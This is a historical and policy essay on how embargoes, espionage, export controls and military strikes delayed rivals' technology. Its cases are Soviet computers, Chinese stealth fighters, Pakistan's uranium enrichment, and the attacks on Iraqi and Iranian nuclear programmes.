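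But Soviet projects that did not copy IBM ran into similar trouble. The Elbrus-1, which resembled an American computer of 1970 but was much more ambitious, could in theory combine up to ten processors, but nearly all the machines known to one CIA source had only one. The CIA expected its successor, the Elbrus-2, to become the first Soviet supercomputer, but it had not gone into production by September 1983, seven years after the first American supercomputer. If the Soviet industry had kept to its own designs, it would still have needed better chips and disks.

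### How much the embargo added

The CIA's two reports give different impressions of how much the embargo mattered. In 1973 its analysts called further Western help "a critical factor" in how soon the Soviets could mass-produce a reliable Ryad. CoCom had hindered Soviet attempts to buy equipment for making integrated circuits, and Moscow had failed to buy a complete plant. In 1985 the CIA did not include the embargo among its nine reasons for the lag, all of which concerned how the Soviet Union ran its economy and its computer industry.

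These positions are compatible, because an embargo can do real harm to an industry that would have lagged anyway. The CIA's 1985 report also says that a complete factory or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan could narrow a particular gap, at least for a time. The 1973 report mostly blamed poor direction and coordination.

Even when the Soviets managed to buy a foreign factory, it could produce far less than it was designed to. They bought a Japanese plant in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, an expensive kind of computer memory that suits military equipment because it withstands radiation. The Japanese handed it over in December 1976, with enough documentation to build more plants like it. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5 percent of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed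 the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. Meanwhile, the Japanese manufacturer had stopped making this kind of memory.

That is only one plant, and the embargo's overall effect is harder to judge. If the embargo were the main cause of the Soviet lag, the gap should be longest in the goods that CoCom controlled most tightly. CoCom restricted chip-making equipment, yet the Soviets were only three to six years behind in memory chips and microprocessors. They were about ten years behind in disks, although Japan and France had sold them some equipment for making disk drives. But the Soviet government worked hardest to get chips, because its armed forces needed them. Much American, British, French and Japanese chip-making equipment reached Soviet laboratories and factories, some of it illegally. The short lag in chips could therefore mean that the embargo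 mattered little, or that it was evaded most where Moscow tried hardest.

The effects of the embargo and of central planning are also hard to separate because both caused the same shortages. A factory without good testing equipment made bad chips, but it might lack that equipment because CoCom had banned the sale, a ministry had failed to order it, or Soviet industry could not make it. The Yerevan plant suggests that Soviet computing would still have lagged even with free access to Western factories, though probably by less.

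A case from submarine building suggests that denial can work well when the follower lacks one particular machine. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, helped the Soviets learn how the navy made its quiet propellers. But Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to make such propellers. In the early 1980s the Soviets bought suitable machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan, with controls from Kongsberg in Norway, in breach of CoCom's rules.

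### The advantage of backwardness

Many scholars would have expected the Soviets to catch up. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described an "advantage of backwardness" that latecomers gain by borrowing what the leaders have developed. They save much of the cost of research and avoid the leaders' failed experiments. They can then spend the savings on improving the product, and perhaps overtake the leaders.

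International relations theorists often applied the same idea to weapons. Kenneth Waltz thought that competition made the great powers' weapons look much the same. Later writers expected globalisation and hacking to speed up copying, since a spy could now steal a whole archive remotely.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, rejected this view in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (2019), an article in the journal *International Security*. They argue that copying weapons was fairly easy around 1900 and has become steadily harder because weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 of 2015 needs 5.6 million. Each new part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number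 of parts.

The Gillis think that this complexity has removed two conditions that once made copying easy. A copier needs *absorptive capacity*, meaning the laboratories, factories, test equipment and experienced staff to use what it learns. Around 1900 a country could get much of this from its civilian industry. Firms that made sewing machines and bicycles had many of the skills needed to make cars, and carmakers could switch to aircraft during the First World War. Civilian industry helps much less with stealth aircraft, whose shapes and materials make them hard for radar to detect. On one such aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch were enough to spoil its stealth.

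The knowledge needed to copy a machine must also be transferable. In 1900 an engineer could often see how a machine worked by looking at it, and one inventor might understand all of it. The knowledge needed to build a fighter is now spread among thousands of people, and much of it is tacit. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruited one of them would learn only a small part of what they collectively knew. Drawings show what the engineers chose, but often not why they chose it or what went wrong when they tried something else.

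The United States discovered how easily such knowledge disappears when it tried to remake a material codenamed Fogbank, which it had produced for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Making Fogbank again took ten years and more than $90 million, even though nobody was trying to keep the process secret from the Americans.

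### German battleships and Chinese stealth fighters

In 1906 the British navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Germany's. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and it had little more than a decade of experience building modern ones. Its navy had known about the new type of ship since 1903 but kept working on older designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, opposed bigger ships because their cost might lose him support in parliament.

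Even so, Germany copied the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. By 1910–11 German companies were making modern turbines without foreign help. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour about as strong as eight-inch British plate. In German tests, Germany's system for aiming guns at long range performed about as well as the best British equipment. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German ones hit their targets, by the Gillis' figures.

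The Chinese case concerns the F-22, which entered service with the US Air Force in 2005. It was the first *fifth-generation* fighter, a type that combines stealth with advanced sensors and software. The F-22 can also cruise faster than sound without its afterburners, which use a lot of fuel. The United States and the European Union had embargoed arms sales to China since 1989, and Congress banned exports of the F-22 even to allies.

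China started work on its own fifth-generation fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s with much more foreign help than Germany had received. Russia licensed China to build the Su-27, an older fighter, and trained its workers. Israel passed on know-how about aircraft design and radar. China obtained an F-117, an early American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers broke into the Pentagon's servers and took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters.

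The J-20 entered service in 2017, and the Gillis doubt that it came close to the F-22. They argue that radar can pick up features at its sides and rear, and that the small wings near its nose make it easier to detect from the front. Their evidence on its electronics is weaker because they had little information about its radar and the software that combines data from its sensors. They inferred trouble there from reported problems with the simpler software that keeps the aircraft stable.

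The evidence about the engines is much better. China spent about $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. As of 2018, engineers reportedly still did not know why it kept failing. The J-20 entered service with an older and weaker Chinese engine. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines. At one point, the engines in China's copy of the Su-27 reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the Russian original.

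In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Already, but Not Yet*, Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College called the metallurgical skills needed for modern fighter engines a "bottleneck" for China. Examining a finished turbine blade would not show Chinese engineers exactly how to cast one.

China seems to have saved little time by copying. The American F-22 project took about twenty years, from the mid-1980s to 2005, and the Chinese J-20 project took about as long. China therefore remained about twelve years behind from start to finish, even if one counts the J-20 as equal to the F-22. Foreign help may still have been useful, since China might have fallen further behind without it.

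The Gillis cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, compared with about $143 million for an F-22. That is a saving of 16 to 30 percent, though they give it as 14 to 20 percent. Copying can't explain all of the saving, because wages are lower in China and the J-20 was the less capable aircraft.

The Gillis also cite a study the US Air Force commissioned in 2017 on restarting F-22 production, which had stopped six years earlier. Restarting would have cost about $10 billion, a quarter of the original fleet's purchase price. Some of that would have paid for tools and suppliers rather than for recovering lost know-how. Still, the United States could not simply resume production, even though it had invented the aircraft and owned all the plans.

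### Critics of the Gillis

Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military technology, agreed with much of the article but doubted its comparison between the battleship *Dreadnought* and stealth. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he argues that the *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, while stealth depended on new research. The Americans and Japanese had thought of a battleship armed entirely with big guns before Britain did, but they built more slowly. Farley suggests that precision-guided missiles and bombs are a better modern comparison, because they too combine existing technologies and China seems to have mastered them more fully than stealth.

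The Gillis answered in the first part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*. They agree that some inventions are harder to copy than others, but say that their theory concerns change over 150 years and that the *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day. Several of its technologies were also quite new, such as steam turbines, which had reached warships only in the late 1890s. They reply that the F-22 could be described as a combination of existing parts just as much as the *Dreadnought* could, because its stealth and engines developed from those of earlier American aircraft.

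The Gillis' reply makes the two cases more comparable, but it leaves out Farley's better example, guided weapons. If China copied these quickly in the same decades in which it struggled with jet engines, the type of weapon matters as well as the period. We cannot tell from two cases a century apart how much each contributes. The Gillis themselves describe some missiles as comparatively cheap and unsophisticated. Their argument is strongest for machines in which many advanced parts must all work together, and such machines were much rarer in 1906.

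Farley also pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. In the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, the Gillis reply that second place may be worth little, because a stealth aircraft has to evade the latest radar and a small flaw can make it visible. They are more struck by how slowly stealth has spread. A Soviet physicist published the basic explanation of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, and American stealth aircraft entered service in the 1980s. Thirty years later, by their account, no other country had a stealth bomber like the B-2 or a fighter as good as the F-22.

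Another critic, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, had written before the article that specific military technologies were not difficult to copy, and had warned that closer links with civilian industry could make military technology "lootable". He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues), published in *International Security* in autumn 2019, and the Gillis replied in the same issue. The dispute matters for AI because commercial companies do most AI work. The Gillis count software among the hardest parts of a jet to copy, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI capabilities spread within months because they are software.

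Even a flawed copy can be useful. According to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities come from China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology, although advanced systems remain difficult to copy. A state with enough good missiles may not need the world's best fighter to keep an enemy's fleet away from its coast.

### Chinese fighters since 2019

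The Gillis' evidence ends in early 2019, and Chinese fighters have improved a good deal since. In 2021 the J-20 appeared at the Zhuhai air show with Chinese engines. By 2025 most outside estimates put the J-20 fleet at around 300 or more, while the United States had built fewer than 200 F-22s. In 2025 China also launched a second stealth fighter, the J-35, by catapult from an aircraft carrier. In December 2024, two tailless prototypes, which seem to belong to a newer generation, flew over Chinese cities. Three months later the United States chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47.

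Engines have improved more slowly. The WS-15, the engine China wanted for the J-20 from the start, had reportedly flown on the aircraft by 2023, but outsiders have little evidence of its reliability or lifespan. Even if it now performs as well as the F-22's engine, China took about two decades longer than the United States to put such an engine into service.

These developments support the Gillis' claim that stolen plans save less time than people expect, but they fit less well with the article's prediction that China would not erode American superiority "any time soon". Chinese engineers have spent more than 25 years designing, testing and repairing stealth fighters, and they have built much of the tacit knowledge they could not steal. A follower that has learned in this way would keep advancing even if the leader stopped.

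The J-20 arrived sooner than American officials expected, much as the Soviet bomb had. In July 2009 Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation aircraft by 2020 and only a handful by 2025. He was defending his decision to stop buying F-22s because he thought the United States had enough. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing, and the last F-22 left the factory that December.

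## Pakistan's uranium enrichment, 1974–1998

Pakistan had far less money and industry than the Soviet Union or China, yet in the 1970s it acquired the *gas centrifuge*, a machine that *enriches* uranium by concentrating the form that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. The other material for bombs is plutonium, which a *reprocessing* plant extracts from used reactor fuel. According to *Maintain Impediments* (Burr, 2019), the United States had worked with the Dutch, the British and the West Germans since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret.

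### From the decision to the tests

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided in 1972 to seek nuclear weapons, after India defeated Pakistan in the 1971 war. He tried plutonium first, and in 1973 began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it called a peaceful explosion.

Enriched uranium became a serious alternative because of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch firm involved in centrifuge development. By October 1975 the Dutch authorities were suspicious of Khan, and his employer moved him to other work. He left for Pakistan on 15 December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). He soon quarrelled with Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, and Bhutto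 gave him his own laboratory.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Bhutto decides to seek nuclear weapons | 1972 |
| Khan founds his laboratory | July 1976 |
| The laboratory first enriches uranium | April 1978 |
| Its uranium reaches weapons grade | Early 1983 |
| Khan reports that a weapon is ready | December 1984 |
| Pakistan tests nuclear weapons | May 1998 |

Khan gave the dates for 1978, 1983 and 1984 in a television interview, which Aftergood (2009) summarised in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan’s Nuclear Program*. Khan said that in December 1984 he told General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, that Pakistan could detonate a weapon at a week's notice. Khan had reason to exaggerate his laboratory's progress, but other evidence roughly fits his account. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified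 American documents, cites research by David Albright, who has studied Khan's network. He found that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983 and spent the next two years testing a device without setting off a nuclear explosion.

If Khan's dates are right, his laboratory needed a little over eight years, about twice as long as the Soviet bomb project after Hiroshima. The next 13 years provide little evidence of Pakistan's technical ability, because its government had political reasons not to test. In 1979 its foreign minister, Agha Shahi, told American officials that "the value of a nuclear capability lies in its possession, not in its use". American aid later depended on Pakistan not testing. Pakistan tested on 28 May 1998, about two weeks after India did.

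### Designs, suppliers and China

The stolen blueprints let Pakistan skip much of the development work that European engineers had done. But the blueprints were incomplete, and Khan's team had to solve a reliability problem that the Dutch had already solved.

Khan's list of suppliers may have been as useful as the drawings. Purchasing agents could order parts and materials separately from many firms, often without revealing the real customer, rather than buy a whole plant from one company, as Bhutto had tried to do in France. The Acronym Institute reports that European companies were eager to do business, and it quotes Khan calling his "intimate knowledge" of their countries and manufacturers an asset. He claimed to have working prototypes within two years.

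China gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). Khan had met Chinese nuclear officials when he attended Mao's funeral in September 1976, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). In return for China's help, Pakistan later helped China build an enrichment plant, and China supplied uranium in the form that Khan's centrifuges needed.

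It is hard to say how much time the Chinese help saved. If the material for two bombs arrived early enough, Pakistan might have been able to make a weapon before its own plant had produced enough. The date Khan's laboratory reached weapons grade therefore doesn't establish when Pakistan could first have had a bomb.

### Controls on one item at a time

American pressure stopped France's sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. The Ford and Carter administrations both opposed the sale, and Carter cut off development aid to Pakistan in September 1977. France then proposed changing the plant so that its product would be useless for weapons. Zia refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and they cancelled the contract in 1978. A CIA study in April 1978 predicted that without the plant the odds of any Pakistani explosive programme would "sharply diminish".

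But Khan's laboratory had already enriched its first uranium. In early October 1978 the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told Shahi that Washington was ready to resume aid. Four days later Joseph Nye, a State Department official, told a leading senator that Pakistan seemed to be acquiring centrifuges.

British customs officers had noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases that year. Pakistani buyers were looking in Britain for electrical equipment that centrifuges need, and they obtained it before the British government acted. Pakistani engineers soon learned to make the equipment themselves.

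Much of what Khan's agents bought was what officials called "gray area" technology, which also had ordinary industrial uses. This made it harder to control than a reprocessing plant. A government could block a sale only if someone recognised what the buyer wanted it for, and a blocked buyer could try another country or order a similar part. Burr describes a secret American and British campaign to persuade other governments to stop such sales.

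In December 1978 American intelligence reported that Pakistan's purchasing network was "more extensive and sophisticated than previously indicated". The next month it concluded that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical designs, plans and expertise, and that further export controls could only "marginally complicate" the programme.

The suppliers also disagreed on how hard to press Pakistan. Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nuclear proliferation, toured Western Europe in November 1979 to ask for a tougher line. French officials told him they had done enough by cancelling their contract. The West Germans would not commit themselves, the Dutch wanted time to think, and the British said that any solution had to involve India.

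### What American intelligence knew

In August 1974 American intelligence estimated that Pakistan would not have nuclear weapons before 1980, and then only with extensive foreign help. In December 1975 it brought the earliest date forward to 1978, assuming that Pakistan would get a reprocessing plant. In a study of 26 April 1978, however, the CIA judged that even a crude device was "probably many years away" and that Pakistan's difficulties might keep it from going nuclear for a decade or longer. The study appeared 20 days after Khan's first success with enrichment.

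The analysts had watched for plutonium, which was reasonable because plutonium was central to modern arsenals. But they had made the same mistake with China, which surprised them by using enriched uranium in its first test in 1964. In 1974 they considered whether there might be a secret centrifuge programme somewhere, and thought it "highly unlikely" that one could go ahead without some sign reaching them. They did not discuss what would happen if the sign came too late. Some accounts also say they thought Pakistan incapable of enriching uranium.

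US forecasts became very accurate once analysts knew what Pakistan was building. In January 1979 they estimated that Pakistan could test a weapon using enriched uranium by 1983, although 1984 was more likely. The later date matches Khan's letter to Zia, which is dated December 1984. Washington therefore had almost six years to respond and a fairly accurate idea of how long it had.

### Why Washington did not stop the programme

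On 24 January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed Zia satellite photographs of the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Zia called the information absurd and offered to let American experts inspect any place they chose. His foreign ministry later withdrew the offer. When Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, visited in March, Zia and Shahi no longer denied the effort to build a bomb, and they refused to halt it.

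American officials knew that Pakistan's fear of India was genuine. During the March talks, Christopher asked Thomas Thornton of the National Security Council staff whether he would seek nuclear weapons if he were president of Pakistan. Thornton replied, "Yes, but I would be acting irrationally."

Hummel thought only a guarantee of Pakistan's security against India, backed by several countries, might persuade Pakistan to stop. Two assistant secretaries of state suggested $290 million in military and economic aid, but their colleagues rejected the idea, partly because Congress would never pay for it. A wider review that month concluded that every approach had poor prospects. Washington suspended aid on 6 April, as American law required, and tried to arrange mutual restraint between India and Pakistan. The Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, turned down a joint agreement and said he would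 act at once to "smash" any Pakistani bomb.

The United States does not seem to have seriously planned to attack Pakistan's nuclear facilities. In September 1979, a senior arms control official told a presidential advisory committee that no plans for a pre-emptive attack were under "active consideration". India and Israel both appear to have considered attacking.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against them. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million in assistance, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". The White House also asked Congress to waive the nuclear sanctions as long as Pakistan did not test a weapon, and Congress agreed after Ronald Reagan took office. By April 1980 the CIA was reporting that Pakistani officials thought Washington had become "reconciled" to Pakistan having a nuclear weapons capability.

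American intelligence continued to follow the programme closely. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia about a new rise in secret purchases. Walters told him that the evidence was "incontrovertible", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. But publicity about the purchases would have endangered the aid Reagan wanted to keep sending. In 1984 and 1985 officials argued over whether to enforce their own "red lines" for Pakistan's nuclear work. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) also cites an arms control official's claim that the State Department may have influenced the trial of a Pakistani smuggler to avoid harming relations with Pakistan.

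The war in Afghanistan was only part of the reason Pakistan's bomb programme survived. Nine months before the invasion, American officials already expected to fail to stop it, and Pakistan already had most of what it needed. However, Pakistan's purchases rose in 1982, which suggests that the programme was not yet self-sufficient. Strict enforcement in the early 1980s might have delayed it, but the United States had decided that a delay was not worth losing Pakistan's help.

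### Why later bomb projects took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that nuclear weapons had become harder to build, despite Pakistan's success. He counted 17 states that had launched a dedicated project to build a nuclear explosive. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, had taken the opposite view in 2009, writing that any well-industrialised society could have a bomb in less than three years.

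| Start of project | Projects | Successes | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

The three later successes were Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. The outcome of Iran's project was still undecided when Hymans wrote, and the other six states had given up.

Hymans thinks bad management explains most of the decline. Scientists and engineers do this work well when political leaders leave technical decisions to them, and the leaders of the early nuclear powers mostly did, even Stalin. Many later projects were in states where one ruler could interfere in anything. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* gives the example of Iraq, which spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s without producing any highly enriched uranium, while Saddam Hussein's government divided and bullied its scientists. China did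 much better under General Nie Rongzhen, who called himself a servant of his experts and delivered a bomb nine years after the project began.

Pakistan fits this theory in that Bhutto gave Khan control of his own laboratory, but it fits less well as an example of a slow project. Hymans gives Pakistan 18 years, from the decision in 1972 to about 1990, when he counts its untested weapons as operational. Using Khan's claim of December 1984 as the end date would give 12 years, and using the 1998 tests would give 26. The average for the later successes would then be 15 or 20 years instead of 17. Either figure is still at least twice the earlier average, but both averages cover only three countries, whose times ranged from five years for South Africa to 29 for North Korea.

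The low success rate is better evidence of a decline than the average time is, but mismanagement may not explain every failure. For example, Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. Hymans himself warns that data on secret projects are unreliable.

### Whether supply controls could have worked

Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat, points out that American specialists have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of nuclear technology or reduce the demand for weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues that supply controls no longer work. He thinks nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Such a programme would also be very hard to detect.

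Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, based this on the history of centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says he and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges using resources that many or most developing countries could now gather. The machines had stayed much the same while ordinary manufacturing improved. He says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, when Khan was building his plant, and concludes that today's controls would not have stopped past programmes.

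Kemp and Hymans disagree partly because they counted different things. Kemp looked at countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, which never built a bomb. Hymans looked only at states that had set out to make a nuclear explosive, and he measured the whole weapons project, so a country that Kemp counts as a success can be missing from Hymans' data.

Kemp and Hymans disagree about how common bad management is. Kemp agrees that a state must know how to run a research programme, but he thinks only Libya and possibly Iraq failed because they couldn't, and he expects this to stop only a few future states. Hymans considers such failure typical of developing countries. Pakistan's case doesn't settle the disagreement. It was poor and succeeded, as Kemp would expect, but it had stolen designs and Chinese help, which he says a state no longer needs.

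After Pakistan had its own plant, Khan's network sold nuclear technology abroad. Libya ordered a complete kit for an enrichment plant from the network and received blueprints for a bomb. It started with more finished equipment than Khan had brought home in 1975, but when it gave up its programme in 2003, international inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

Neither Hymans nor Kemp thinks export controls did much to cause the failures. Hymans notes that the controls were weak until the early 1990s, well after projects had begun to slow. But he says that Iraq became dependent on "unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers", and controls are one reason a state has to deal with such suppliers. Kemp accepts that technical barriers can make a badly run programme worse. Export controls may therefore have delayed Iraq more than Pakistan, because Iraq struggled to use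 what it bought, while Pakistan's engineers could copy a part once they had a sample.

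## Sabotage and bombing of the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had started up. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as many as 15 years, and American officials have often cited it as a success. But several scholars who have studied Iraqi sources think it made an Iraqi bomb more likely.

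The delay is harder to estimate for Iraq and Iran than for the Soviet Union and Pakistan, where forecasters could eventually compare their guesses with the date the country got a bomb. Iraq never finished a bomb, and nobody has shown that Iran has built one.

### What the Osirak reactor could have produced

Iraq had asked France for a type of reactor that could make enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France sold it a research reactor instead. Israel first tried sabotage. In 1979 its agents used explosives to damage the reactor cores while they were still in France, and they may also have killed three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme.

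Reiter's 2005 article *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. A bomb needs at least five kilograms, and that amount is enough only with an advanced design that Iraq may not have been able to build. The last column shows how long the reactor would have taken to make five kilograms at each estimated rate.

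| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 2 to 3 months |

The CIA thought that output could reach ten kilograms a year if Iraq surrounded the core with extra uranium, but that inspectors or the French would probably notice.

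All these figures assume that Iraq could have made plutonium undisturbed, which Reiter doubts. French technicians worked at the reactor all the time and filed daily reports. Making plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used more fuel than research, and France supplied the fuel.

Roger Richter, a former inspector at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was less confident. Iraq had kept the agency's inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, and could have done so again. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter's argument depends on France being willing to stop supplying Iraq, and France's record is mixed. In the late 1970s France tried to switch Iraq to a fuel that was useless for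 bombs. Iraq refused, and in 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, as the original contract required.

### What Iraq did after the raid

In September 1981 Saddam Hussein put Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist and a prisoner since 1979, back to work. Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and would build a bomb in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors kept visiting the ruined reactor while the weapons work went on elsewhere. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The $10 billion is about ten times what other accounts say Iraq spent in the 1980s, so the increase in staff is probably a better measure of the programme's growth.

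*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on several new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid had mixed effects. The raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower route to a bomb, through enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Despite much waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. The Iraqi programme had been drifting before the raid, according to a summary of her article in The National Interest, *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Her later policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant to use the reactor to learn skills it would need if it ever acquired a better one that inspectors did not watch.

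Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991. Tamsett attributes this to the forced switch to enrichment, which posed problems Iraq could not solve in time. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the US National Security Council, argued that even a modest delay was enough, because the inspections and sanctions after the Gulf War then stopped Iraq for good. Ephraim Kam, an Israeli strategist cited by Israel National News, thought that if Iraq had kept the reactor, it would probably have had a weapon before it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

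Reiter doubts that Iraq could have had a bomb by 1991 on either route. Its scientists had not yet solved several design problems common to any bomb. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge and planned to build a thousand. Jafar expected enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated enough for two by 1995. Iraq at the "threshold" was therefore still a few years from a weapon.

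Much of the disagreement depends on what Saddam wanted before June 1981. If he had already ordered a bomb, the raid destroyed one possible source of material for it; otherwise, it gave him a reason to order one. In 1975 he had publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, which supports the raid's defenders. The evidence of a direct order is weaker. Reiter dates one to December 1979, but his source is Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar" and who, in Albright's view, exaggerated his experiences. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems better supported, and it makes Barak's figure of 15 years hard to believe.

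Pollack's point remains, though it depends on luck. The delay was useful because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to admit inspectors, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), US State Department analysts thought the raid had set Iraq back only temporarily and expected Iraq to spend years evading inspectors. The size of the secret programme still shocked inspectors when they arrived in 1991.

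### Stuxnet

The next important attack was Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there.

IAEA inspectors visited Natanz throughout, so outsiders could compare the damage with the plant's output. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in January 2010. But the plant's production of low-enriched uranium rose from about 85 kilograms a month in the autumn of 2009 to about 120 the following spring, evidently because the remaining machines were working better.

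Estimates of the delay differ because people compared these figures with different expectations. Officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years. Albright's institute thought the worm had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but not the growth of Iran's uranium stock. In a 2013 article for the *RUSI Journal*, Ivanka Barzashka called the evidence of damage circumstantial and suggested that Iran may even have benefited on balance. Jon Lindsay judged the effect slight and temporary in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013).

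The output figures fit a delay of months better than one of two years. The higher estimate could still be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, but its centrifuges often broke down even without sabotage.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian military and nuclear sites. The United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating.

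President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the setback at one to two years and "probably closer to two", as quoted in TRT World's *Pentagon says US air strikes 'degraded' Iran’s nuclear programme*. A year later the Israeli military analyst Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, put it at three to five years. These are the main estimates:

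| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, first assessment | A setback of a few months |
| June 2025 | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | A setback of many years |
| June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Iran could enrich uranium again within months |
| July 2025 | Pentagon | A setback of one to two years |
| Summer 2025 | US intelligence agencies | Nine months to a year to build a bomb |
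| May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | No change |
| June 2026 | Israeli press analysis | A setback of three to five years |

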